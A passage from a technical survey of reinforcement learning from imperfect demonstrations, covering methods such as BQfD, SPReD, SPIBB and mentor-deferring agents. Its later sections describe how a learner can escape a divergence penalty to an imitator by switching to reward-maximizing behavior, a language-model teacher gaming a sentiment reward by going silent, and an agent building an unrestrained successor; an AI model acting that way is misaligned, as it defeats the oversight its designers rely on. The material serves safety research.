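The second sum helps when the probabilities are estimates, especially early on, because the learner often has more data on the demonstrator's choice than on any one of its own actions. The learner spreads its trials in a state over all its actions, while the demonstrator's moves there all come from one policy. If the probabilities were exact, the second sum would change nothing, since the method assumes that the learner can duplicate whatever the demonstrator does.

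In states the demonstrator seldom visits, one lucky move can make its action look excellent, and the learner can't make the demonstrator try again. Price and Boutilier therefore restrict the second sum to states where the learner knows the demonstrator's moves accurately enough. The learner subtracts c standard deviations from each of the two values to get a lower bound, then uses the value with the higher bound.

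For example, suppose an action leads either to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0, the current state has no reward, γ is 0.9 and c is 1. The counts include one imaginary observation of each outcome, so neither count starts at zero.

| Action | Chance of the good state | Count | Value | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's best, early | 3/4 | 4 | 6.75 | 1.74 | 5.01 |
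| Learner's best, later | 3/4 | 100 | 6.75 | 0.39 | 6.36 |
| Demonstrator's, seen often | 2/3 | 99 | 6.00 | 0.42 | 5.58 |
| Demonstrator's, seen once | 2/3 | 3 | 6.00 | 2.12 | 3.88 |

Early on, the learner prefers the action it has often seen the demonstrator take, by 5.58 to 5.01, even though its own action has the higher estimated value. After more trials, it prefers its own action, with the same estimate. But if it has seen the demonstrator in this state only once, it rejects the demonstrator's action from the start. The 2ε rule always favors the demonstrator when there is doubt, whereas this test penalizes whichever action the learner knows less about.

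When the learner chooses the demonstrator's action, it still has to identify that action. It picks whichever of its own actions has estimated outcomes most similar to the demonstrator's, and early in training this choice may be wrong.

The standard deviations in the table are also calculated as if the values 10 and 0 were certain. Price and Boutilier acknowledge that the test should ideally include uncertainty about later states. *Some Supervision Required* (2022), which uses a critic's uncertainty to decide how to bring in an existing policy, tries to do this by adding up the discounted sizes of the Bellman errors along the path ahead. A network trained to predict that sum directly was very unstable, so the method predicts its root. Small Bellman errors are only indirect evidence of accuracy, though, because they show that a critic's values match its own targets, which can also be wrong.

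### Bayesian Q-learning from an imperfect expert

Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, treat each demonstrated action as evidence about the true values. They object to the Q-filter because it judges demonstrations by learned values that are often unreliable and keep changing.

Their method, BQfD, makes the same kind of assumption as Q2RL, that better actions are exponentially more likely. The expert takes an action with probability proportional to exp( η q\*(s,a) ), where q\* is the action's value under the best possible play afterwards and η sets how reliable the expert is. After each ordinary Bellman update, the learner corrects its estimates in states with a demonstration:

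Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η w [ 1(a = a_E) − exp( η Q(s,a) ) / Σ_b exp( η Q(s,b) ) ]

The bracket is what the expert did minus what the current estimates predict an expert would do. It raises the demonstrated action and lowers the others, and it is small when the estimates already favor the expert's choice. This is the same push as the cross-entropy loss that Fujii and colleagues used for football players. The new part is w, an estimate of how uncertain the learner still is about the value. An exact w would require inverting large matrices, so BQfD approximates it from the number of visits n:

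w = (β² + 4n) / (β + n)²

Suppose η = 3 and β = 10, and the critic estimates 0.4 for the expert's action and 0.6 for the only alternative. The expert model predicts the expert's action with probability 0.35. After 10 visits to each action, w is 0.35, and one correction raises the estimate for the expert's action by 0.68 and lowers the other by the same amount, which puts the expert's action well ahead. After 100 visits to each, w is 0.04 and the correction is only 0.08, so the alternative stays ahead.

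The Q-filter drops the pull toward the demonstrator as soon as the critic disagrees. In BQfD, disagreement strengthens the pull and only experience weakens it, which amounts to annealing on a separate schedule for each action in each state. The neural-network version protects demonstrations less, because it multiplies the weight of each one by a power of the probability that the learner's own estimates assign to the action. A demonstrated action that the critic rates badly therefore counts for less.

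Che and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 50 rows in which the learner drops one row per step and chooses left or right. Each step right carries a small penalty, and the bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. The single demonstration always went right. With the treasure, both BQfD and DQfD found the reward after one episode, much sooner than a learner without an imitation term. With the bomb, DQfD kept failing, while BQfD learned to avoid the corner, though the misleading demonstration slowed its learning. The learner can easily detect the demonstrator's mistake here because it receives the bomb's full penalty in one visit.

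BQfD had the highest average score in four of six Atari games, with one human episode per game. In Video Pinball it scored 30,668, compared with 17,235 for DQfD and 8,619 for the learner without an imitation term. Each game had only three runs and scores varied widely, so some leads mean little, such as 7,377 to 7,067 in Chopper Command. The team also tuned BQfD on one of the six games but took the other learners' settings from earlier papers. BQfD's advantage appeared mostly late in training, which surprised the team.

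A visit count doesn't measure how accurate a value estimate is. With a neural network, w shrinks as the learner revisits an action, even if thousands of visits have trained the action's value toward a wrong target.

### Two weights from ten critics

SPReD, the method in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, estimates uncertainty from an ensemble of ten critics. For each demonstrated state, all ten score both the demonstrated action and the actor's action. The demonstrated action's scores have mean Q̂_E and standard deviation σ_E, and the actor's have mean Q̂_L and standard deviation σ_L. SPReD then multiplies the cloning loss for that demonstration by a weight between 0 and 1. It can compute this weight in two ways.

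The probability weight is the chance that the demonstrated action is better, if both values follow bell curves:

p_P = Φ( (Q̂_E − Q̂_L) / √(σ_E² + σ_L²) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The exponential weight depends on the size of the lead:

p_E = exp(A/β) − 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where A is Q̂_E − Q̂_L and β is ten times the average interquartile range of the two sets of scores. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half, about 1.35 standard deviations for a bell curve.)

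Suppose the means are 1.0 for the demonstrated action and 1.2 for the learner's, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The combined deviation is 0.5, so the probability weight is Φ(−0.4), or about 0.34. The Q-filter would give 0 because the learner's action has the higher mean, and the exponential weight would also be 0 because A is negative.

The next table varies the deviations, keeping their ratio, and also shows the case in which the demonstrated action leads by 0.2.

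| Combined deviation | p_P, learner leads | p_E, learner leads | p_P, demonstrator leads | p_E, demonstrator leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.004 |

With little uncertainty, the probability weight behaves like the Q-filter. As uncertainty grows, the probability weight tends to one half and the exponential weight tends to zero. A learner with no information about the two values therefore half copies the demonstrator under the probability weight and ignores the demonstrator under the exponential weight. The paper describes both weights as cautious and shows that, for small leads, they can be made to change at the same rate, so that they differ only by a constant of one half, which is also the difference between their defaults.

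Neither weight falls back fully on the demonstrator. A rule that did so would keep the full cloning loss unless the learner's action led by more than some multiple of the combined deviation. In the example, a lead of 0.2 is less than one deviation of 0.5, so such a rule would go on copying. (Rules that return to a baseline policy when the evidence is thin can come with proofs.)

The right default depends on how good the demonstrator is. In one test, 99 of 100 demonstrations were random and one was expert. Most probability weights stayed near one half for about the first million steps, so the learner kept imitating random moves at about half strength. The weights then separated, and nearly all fell toward zero. With a skilled demonstrator, the exponential weight's default would make too little use of good demonstrations.

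The theory and the code also differ on the exponential weight. The paper proves that as uncertainty disappears, the weight for a better demonstrated action tends to exp(1/10) − 1, or about 0.11. The proof uses the interquartile range of the two sets of scores pooled together, which never gets smaller than the gap between the sets. The algorithm averages the two separate ranges, which shrink to zero, so its weight rises to 1. The algorithm's version makes more sense, since a learner that is sure the demonstrator is right should copy the demonstrated action.

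This weight also needs a good estimate of the spread. With two critics instead of ten, its success rate on a pick-and-place task fell from 89% to 15%, while the probability weight's fell much less.

Another weakness of the probability weight is that it treats the two values as independent. A critic that overrates one action in a state may also overrate the other, and the shared error cancels when the two are compared. If the critics' scores for the two actions had a correlation of 0.9 in the example, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.18 instead of 0.5, and the weight would be 0.14 instead of 0.34. Comparing the two scores within each critic would account for this. The team tried two alternatives to the formula, pairing critics at random and comparing every critic with every other, and both did worse.

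### Whether soft weights reduce the variance of the gradient

A lemma in the SPReD paper states that the cloning gradient has no more variance with soft weights than with a yes-or-no filter. Its two listed assumptions are that the gradients are bounded and that the demonstrations are independent samples.

Weighting demonstrations by probability can give the cloning gradient a higher variance than the Q-filter does. Suppose that for every demonstration in a batch, the critic values the demonstrator's action at 1.0 and the learner's at 1.2, as in the example. The Q-filter rejects every demonstration, so its cloning gradient is always zero and has no variance. The probability weight multiplies each gradient by 0.345. If the unweighted gradients are +1 and −1 equally often, the weighted ones are ±0.345, with a variance of 0.119.

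The proof needs a further assumption, which is that the filter makes its decision by a random draw and accepts each demonstration with probability p_P. Under that assumption, with g for a single gradient,

Var(filtered gradient) = E[ g² p_P (1 − p_P) ] + Var( p_P g )

The last term is the variance with soft weights, and the other term can't be negative, so the lemma follows. In the example, a filter that accepted 34.5% of the demonstrations at random would have a variance of 0.226 + 0.119 = 0.345.

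The real Q-filter makes no random draw. It compares two numbers, and as long as they don't change, neither does its decision. The assumption is more realistic over a whole training run, during which a noisy critic may reverse its ranking many times. On a simulated pushing task, the team did measure lower gradient variance with both soft weights than with yes-or-no decisions. The benefit may therefore be real, but it rests on that measurement and not on the lemma. (The proof doesn't cover the exponential weight, as the paper acknowledges.)

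Low variance doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. For example, a filter that rejected every good demonstration would have zero variance.

The paper also proves that both weights on an inferior demonstrated action eventually vanish. The proof uses the 2ε argument in the other direction. If the estimates are within ε of the true values and the demonstrated action is worse than the actor's by more than 2ε, the demonstrated action must also have the lower estimated value. But the result assumes that the critics' average converges to the true values for every action, so it doesn't apply to a critic whose estimates stay wrong.

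### When critics agree and are wrong

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument for ensembles, which is that critics give similar values where data are plentiful and different values where data are scarce. But their disagreement can only reveal errors that differ between critics.

SPReD's ten critics train on the same batches and toward the same targets, so they differ only in their random starting weights. SPReD uses one batch for all ten because it is fast, and cites earlier work as evidence that random starting weights give enough variety. If an overrated action makes the shared target too high by 2, all ten critics learn the inflated value, and further training narrows the spread of their estimates around it. For example, if the learner's action is really worth 1.2 and the demonstrator's 2.0, the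 critics may settle near 3.2 and 2.0, with deviations of 0.05. The probability weight is then practically zero, and even a rule that required a lead of ten combined deviations would allow the override. Adding critics would measure the spread more precisely but would not reduce the shared error.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a related flaw in learners that subtract the ensemble's standard deviation from its average to keep value estimates cautious. Many such learners also train every critic toward one shared target that already has the deviation subtracted. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that, for very wide neural networks, using this shared target can make the final estimate higher than if nothing had been subtracted.

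With separate targets, each critic passes its own errors back from later states to earlier ones, and the learner then measures the spread across critics as a standard deviation, which can't be negative. With a shared target, the learner measures the spread at each step and then passes those amounts back, and the way the network generalizes can multiply some of them by a negative factor. For example, if the spread is 0.2 at this step and 1.0 at the next, and the factor is −0.5, the total penalty is 0.2 + (−0.5 × 1.0) = −0.3, which is a bonus.

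Shared targets produced such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems. Ghasemipour and colleagues propose training completely separate critics, each with its own targets, and this method clearly beat earlier ones on difficult maze tasks. Ensembles that share parts of a network use less computation and did well on easy tasks, but they failed on the hard ones. These results show that the way critics are trained affects what their disagreement means. They don't show that SPReD has the same flaw, because they come from offline learners and SPReD's target is the lower of two critics' values.

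Even with separate targets, the critics all learn from the same recordings. In the two-state example of Fujimoto and colleagues, ten learners would all overvalue action 1 in state B, where none had seen it, and their estimates would agree. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) partly remedies this by adding a different fixed random function to each critic. Training cancels these functions only where there are data, so the critics keep disagreeing elsewhere. The paper leaves open which random functions suit deep networks.

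Ensembles of cloned policies can fail in a similar way. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), a learner loses reward when the clones disagree more than they usually do on the expert's data. For learners with one type of policy, the disagreement often stayed below that threshold, so the reward was positive almost everywhere and gave little guidance.

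Changing how the critics are trained doesn't help if they all lack the same input. In Huang and colleagues' drawer task, the cameras probably couldn't show whether the robot's grip was firm. Ten value models using those camera images could all have scored the operators' best segments low enough to be discarded.

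## Departure rules with proven guarantees

Some departure rules have proven guarantees. When there is little evidence, they return the decision to the demonstrator's policy or to a mentor, a stricter default than either of SPReD's.

### Leaving rare actions at the baseline's probability

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, study a learner that can't practice and has only a fixed set of recordings of an existing policy, the baseline. The learner knows how likely the baseline is to take each action. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state of the recordings. If an action's count in a state is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action there with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that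 meet the threshold.

Here is one state with N = 10:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Count in the recordings | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Probability under ordinary Q-learning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability under SPIBB | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The third action has the highest estimate, but only two recordings support it. Its probability stays at 0.1 however high the estimate is, and the other 0.9 goes to the better of the first two actions.

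SPIBB uses the same probabilities in its Bellman targets. The value it passes back from this state is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 1.58, while ordinary Q-learning would pass back 5.0. The overestimate still raises this value, but only in proportion to how often the baseline takes the action.

The third action's probability would also stay at 0.1 if its estimated value were −5. If that action is a mistake the baseline makes one time in ten, SPIBB keeps making it. A variant lets the learner lower a rare action's probability but not raise it, so it would stop making the mistake. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this variant, but it performed better than the original in most of their tests and was also safer. It lost this advantage when a random policy collected the data. They explain that the variant benefits from a baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions.

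### What SPIBB guarantees

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) + Δ − (4V_max/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N) · log( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) )

Here ρ is the expected return from the starting state, π is the new policy and π_b the baseline. Δ is the improvement that π achieves in a model of the environment built from the recordings. V_max is an upper limit on the size of the return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The last term allows for errors in the model. A higher N shrinks that term but leaves the learner fewer actions to change, so Δ tends to shrink as well.

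The bound is very loose. One test problem was a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal. At δ = 0.1 and N = 10, the last term is about 179, although no return on this grid can exceed 1. N would need to be about 32 million to bring the term down to 0.1, whereas the thresholds that worked in practice were around 5 to 20. The theorem shows that the error shrinks as N grows, but the evidence that SPIBB is safe at such small thresholds comes from experiments.

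On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets and trained each method on each one. Ordinary learning from the recordings beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in a dataset, and a lucky outcome made them look excellent. In the worst 1% of runs, SPIBB still did at least as well as the baseline, except when N was very low and the dataset had only ten episodes.

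How much this caution helps depends on the quality of the baseline. On random problems with 50 states and a nearly optimal baseline, only SPIBB and its variant stayed safe in the worst runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning did better on small datasets and was also safe, because almost any change was an improvement.

### Softer limits and cloned baselines

SPIBB either fixes an action's probability or leaves it completely free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget ε for each state:

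Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The error bound e(s,a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the action's count, so changing the probability of a rare action uses up the budget faster. In the example, e = 1/√count gives bounds of 0.13, 0.18 and 0.71. With a budget of 0.1, the learner can move about 0.32 of probability from the first action to the second, or about 0.12 from the first to the third. The third action's probability could thus rise from 0.1 to 0.22, which SPIBB would forbid.

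This flexibility weakens the guarantee. The simpler theorem limits the loss to εV_max/(1−γ), but only if the new policy's actions have an average advantage of at least zero over the baseline in every state of the estimated model. The algorithm always meets that condition if it stops after one round of improvement. For repeated rounds, the proof needs an extra assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next, and the bound grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ). In tests, the soft version still performed better on average than SPIBB and was safer.

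Both methods need the baseline's action probabilities, which are unknown for a human demonstrator. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate each probability as the action's share of the recorded visits to a state. In the example, the estimates are 60/92, 30/92 and 2/92, or 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, so the third action stays at 0.02 instead of 0.1. An action that never occurs in a visited state gets a probability of zero, so SPIBB never takes it there. This prevents extrapolation error completely, but it also rules out any better action that the demonstrator never tried.

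Estimating the baseline adds another possible loss to the bound:

(2R_max/(1−γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where n is the number of recorded episodes, R_max is the largest reward, and the guarantee now holds with probability 1 − δ − 2δ′. No choice of N reduces this term. Without it, as Simão and colleagues point out, a learner could pretend that an empty dataset came from a perfect policy and then claim to match that policy. (One step of the proof is informal. It treats the estimated baseline as if it were independent of the data behind it, on the argument that the dependence can only help.)

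They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using 1,000 datasets of each size. The baseline scored 2.27 on average. The table gives each method's average score and, in brackets, how often its policy beat that baseline. The cloned baselines are neural networks.

| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3.2%) |
| Double Q-learning | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (7.6%) |
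| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 (92.8%) | 3.34 (99.2%) |
| SPIBB, cloned baseline | 2.29 (58.2%) | 2.97 (97.3%) |
| Soft version, cloned baseline | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |

With 10,000 steps, SPIBB nearly always beat the demonstrator, even though the clone it fell back on was clearly worse than the demonstrator. With 3,000 steps, it beat the demonstrator only slightly more than half the time. Because the helicopter's state is continuous, the learner replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the recordings contain. The proofs don't cover this substitution.

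Researchers are still extending these methods. *Deep SPI* (2025) bases its bounds on the errors of a learned world model. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment so that it needs fewer recordings. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions.

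### Planning for the worst plausible world

Exact counts are useful only if the learner keeps returning to the same states. In a complicated environment it may never see the same state twice, and an action that was safe last week may be dangerous now. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealized agent designed for such environments. The agent keeps a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates its belief in each one by Bayes' rule.

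The agent ranks the models by the probability it assigns them and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a constant β. When it acts on its own, it follows the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest.

The agent can also defer to a mentor. At each step it compares three quantities, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- X estimates what following the mentor would be worth. The agent draws one hypothesis about the mentor's policy and one world-model at random, according to its beliefs, and computes the value of that policy in that model.
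- Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own chosen policy.
- Z is positive random noise, drawn afresh each time. It can be arbitrarily close to zero and sometimes exceeds 1.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Suppose it has three world-models and only one candidate policy:

| World-model | Belief | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

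At β = 0.95, models A and B have a combined probability of only 0.9 under the agent's beliefs, so the agent has to include C, which makes Y 0.2. If X is 0.7, the agent defers whenever Z is below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time if Z is uniform between 0 and 2. At β = 0.85, A and B are enough, so Y is 0.8 and the agent never defers. The policy's average value across all three models is 0.80, so an agent that planned for the average would not defer in either case.

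Since X and Y both lie between 0 and 1, this choice of Z makes the comparison trigger deferral at most half the time. The agent is certain to defer only when Y is zero, which means every policy has zero value in at least one of the models the agent takes seriously.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Two of their results describe the long run. With probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proofs assume that the true environment is among the world-models, that the mentor's real policy is among the hypotheses about the mentor, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The proofs give no convergence rate, so the agent could do worse than the mentor for any finite length of time.

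The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognize from the history so far and the next action, within certain limits on computing time and memory. In the corridor, E could be stepping in the wet paint. With high probability, the agent never causes E in its whole lifetime unless a mentor's action has caused it first. This holds even if nobody tells the agent what E is and the reward doesn't account for it.

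The proof uses a modified copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can lower the agent's belief in the copy relative to the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays in the set of models that the agent plans for, so any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value. If there is none, Y is zero and the mentor takes over.

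The probability of respecting the precedent is at least 1 − (1−β)/w_E, where w_E is the agent's initial belief in the doctored copy. If that belief is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in 100 million. The agent must then plan for extremely unlikely worlds, so it may need the mentor's help for a long time. Starting with a long period under the mentor's control would help, because it raises the agent's belief in the true model and therefore in the copy.

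Unlike an imitator, this agent can surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, for a reward of 1, and tails, for a reward of ½. However close β is to 1, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An outside observer will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased, an event that the mentor alone would be unlikely to cause. If the theorem covers this event and β is high enough, the flip that convinces the observer will probably be one of the mentor's own. So the agent is unlikely to take the last step toward E, but it can still take most of the earlier ones, and trusting the mentor has to include trusting it to act well in situations the agent has created.

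These results are all theoretical. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only with very simple model classes, and they report no experiments.

### Why a penalty for leaving a learned imitator can fail

A more practical way to keep a learner close to a trusted person is to penalize it for diverging from a clone of that person's behavior. Rudner and colleagues found that this penalty can be too strong where the clone has no data, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that it can also be too weak.

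The penalty measures the learner's divergence from the imitator, but the divergence that matters is from the trusted demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. A learner that also takes it with probability 0.001 receives no penalty, yet its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

An ideal Bayesian imitator has to leave such gaps because it can't rule out behavior it has never had a chance to observe. The proof shows this with another doctored model. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is a variant that behaves identically until some new event E and then maximizes reward by any available means, so demonstrations recorded before E fit both equally well. This variant allows the learner to maximize reward in the same way after E, whereas the doctored model of the world in the safety theorem made the agent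 cautious.

The probability the imitator assigns to the variant depends mainly on how many extra bits a program needs to describe E, the reward and the switch in behavior. If that takes 20 bits, the probability is about one in a million. The learner can therefore switch to maximizing reward while adding only about 20 bits of divergence in total. This divergence is added only once, because after the switch the imitator also predicts that the new behavior will continue. Over 1,000 steps, it averages 0.02 bits per step, so a penalty applied at each step might be very small.

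More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that is still new can take longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing the divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. Under that constraint, only reward-maximizing actions become more probable, even if the imitator is perfect.

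To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies were according to an automatic sentiment rater. The base model, Mixtral, also served as both the student and the imitator. The learner had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for its divergence over the whole conversation, instead of a penalty at each step.

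With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget to establish the silence in the first few turns, and continuing it used almost none. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to this one 89% of the time. It preferred the untrained teacher to the one with a budget of 10 nats 85% of the time.

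The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a learner can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that a real teacher would rarely follow. The theory's more alarming conclusion also depends on the best way to earn reward usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't show. Mixtral is also only a rough stand-in for an ideal Bayesian imitator.

### An imitator that leaves doubtful actions out

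Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, whereas a Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities from its hypotheses. The probability left over across all actions is the chance that the pessimistic imitator queries the demonstrator for help.

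Suppose it has three hypotheses about a demonstrator who can go left or right:

| Hypothesis | Belief | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Pessimistic, all three plausible | | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pessimistic, first two plausible | | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A hypothesis counts as plausible if the belief in it is at least α times the combined belief in it and all the hypotheses ranked above it. At α = 0.05, all three hypotheses qualify. The imitator then never goes left, goes right 60% of the time and asks for help the other 40%. At α = 0.2, the third hypothesis no longer qualifies, since 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1, and the imitator asks for help only 10% of the time.

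If α is small enough, the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set forever with high probability. The imitator's probability for an action then never exceeds the demonstrator's, so the learner's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Limiting the first therefore also limits the second. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator assigns it zero probability, and any policy that takes it has an infinite penalty.

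The learner can improve on the demonstrator by taking the demonstrator's better actions more often, but a tight limit on departures preserves the demonstrator's consistent mistakes.

The probability of asking for help falls to zero, and the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. A probability that falls as t^−0.4 satisfies this condition but would still lead to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

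Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of imitators might approximate the plausible set, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without strong reason to think it covers every relevant hypothesis.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), the learner decides when to ask a mentor for help by measuring distance. The paper starts from a problem that no learner can solve alone, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. A mentor can tell the learner which action to take.

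Their learner predicts which action the mentor would take. It then finds the nearest earlier state where the mentor chose that action, counting only states where it asked for help because it was far from familiar states. If that nearest state is further away than a threshold, the learner asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it follows its prediction. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

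The key assumption is that an action that was right in one state is nearly as good in a similar state, with a possible loss proportional to the distance between the states. The proof also requires the learner to measure these distances perfectly and the mentor's policy to belong to a known, sufficiently simple class.

Under these assumptions, the total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and the number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps T. The mentor's reward comes from a separate run from the same starting state, so an irreversible mistake by the learner counts against it for all the remaining time. Both bounds grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. At that rate, ignoring constants, the learner would make requests on about 3% of a million steps in one dimension and 53% in ten. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds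 barely sublinear when n is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

This learner never uses rewards, so it has no value estimate that could override the mentor. It therefore can't be misled by a critic's errors, but it is proven only to approach the mentor's performance, and it has no way to detect the mentor's mistakes.

### An agent with little to gain from novelty

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to a reward-maximizing agent and simplifies Cohen and Hutter's design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. The agent maximizes its ordinary expected value. Once it comes to expect rewards near the top of the range it considers possible, trying anything new offers little further gain and some chance of a huge loss.

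If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L+1)p. It hands control to a mentor when that value is −1 or below, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L+1). When L = 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to guarantee the handover.

The safety result no longer depends on probability. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event and C is a constant, the agent's own policy never causes that event before a mentor does. A higher L covers more complicated events but can make the agent defer more often. The expected number of these safety deferrals is at most

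(L/(1−γ)) · ln(1/w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true environment. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. This is only an upper limit, but it doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime.

The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, to learn strategies it wouldn't find by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually performs at least as well as its best mentor almost all the time. The number of steps on which it falls short by more than a small amount grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), whereas Cohen and Hutter gave no rate.

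The schedule in the proof requires a lot of mentor time, though. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and keeps control for ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time after a million steps, 26% after a billion and 4% after a trillion. A designer could phase mentors out faster, but this proof wouldn't cover that schedule.

Like its predecessor, the agent cannot be computed exactly, and no one has tested it in experiments. It also treats good and bad novelty alike. If some simple event marks a level of performance that no mentor can reach, and L is high enough, the agent will never reach that level either. Ebtekar and Cohen add that a mentor may inherit a dangerous situation from whoever acted before it. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who takes control of the original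 agent may be unable to stop the successor.

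## What benchmarks with imperfect demonstrations show

Most departure rules used in practice lack proofs, so the evidence for them comes from benchmarks. Researchers give several learners the same flawed demonstrations and compare how well each learns to do the task. The conclusions they can draw depend on where the flaws came from.

### How researchers make imperfect demonstrations

The easiest way to produce imperfect demonstrations is to train an expert and add random noise to its actions. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, which introduced SPReD, did this for five of its eight robot tasks. Researchers can set the quality of the demonstrations by adjusting the noise, but random errors are unusually easy to undo. If the expert's command is 0.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 noisy commands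 from similar states is off by only about 0.02. A clone trained on squared error learns that average. If a person always moved too slowly and gave a command of 0.4 instead, the clone would learn 0.4. Noisy demonstrations also give the critic data on the results of many slightly different actions, which a careful person's recordings don't.

Partly trained policies do make consistent mistakes. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) took demonstrations for simulated walking robots from a partly trained Soft Actor-Critic learner, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) used an early checkpoint of the same algorithm. But such a demonstrator was trained to maximize the same reward as the learner, usually from the same inputs. It therefore usually has no information that the learner lacks, and its actions don't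 account for anything the reward leaves out.

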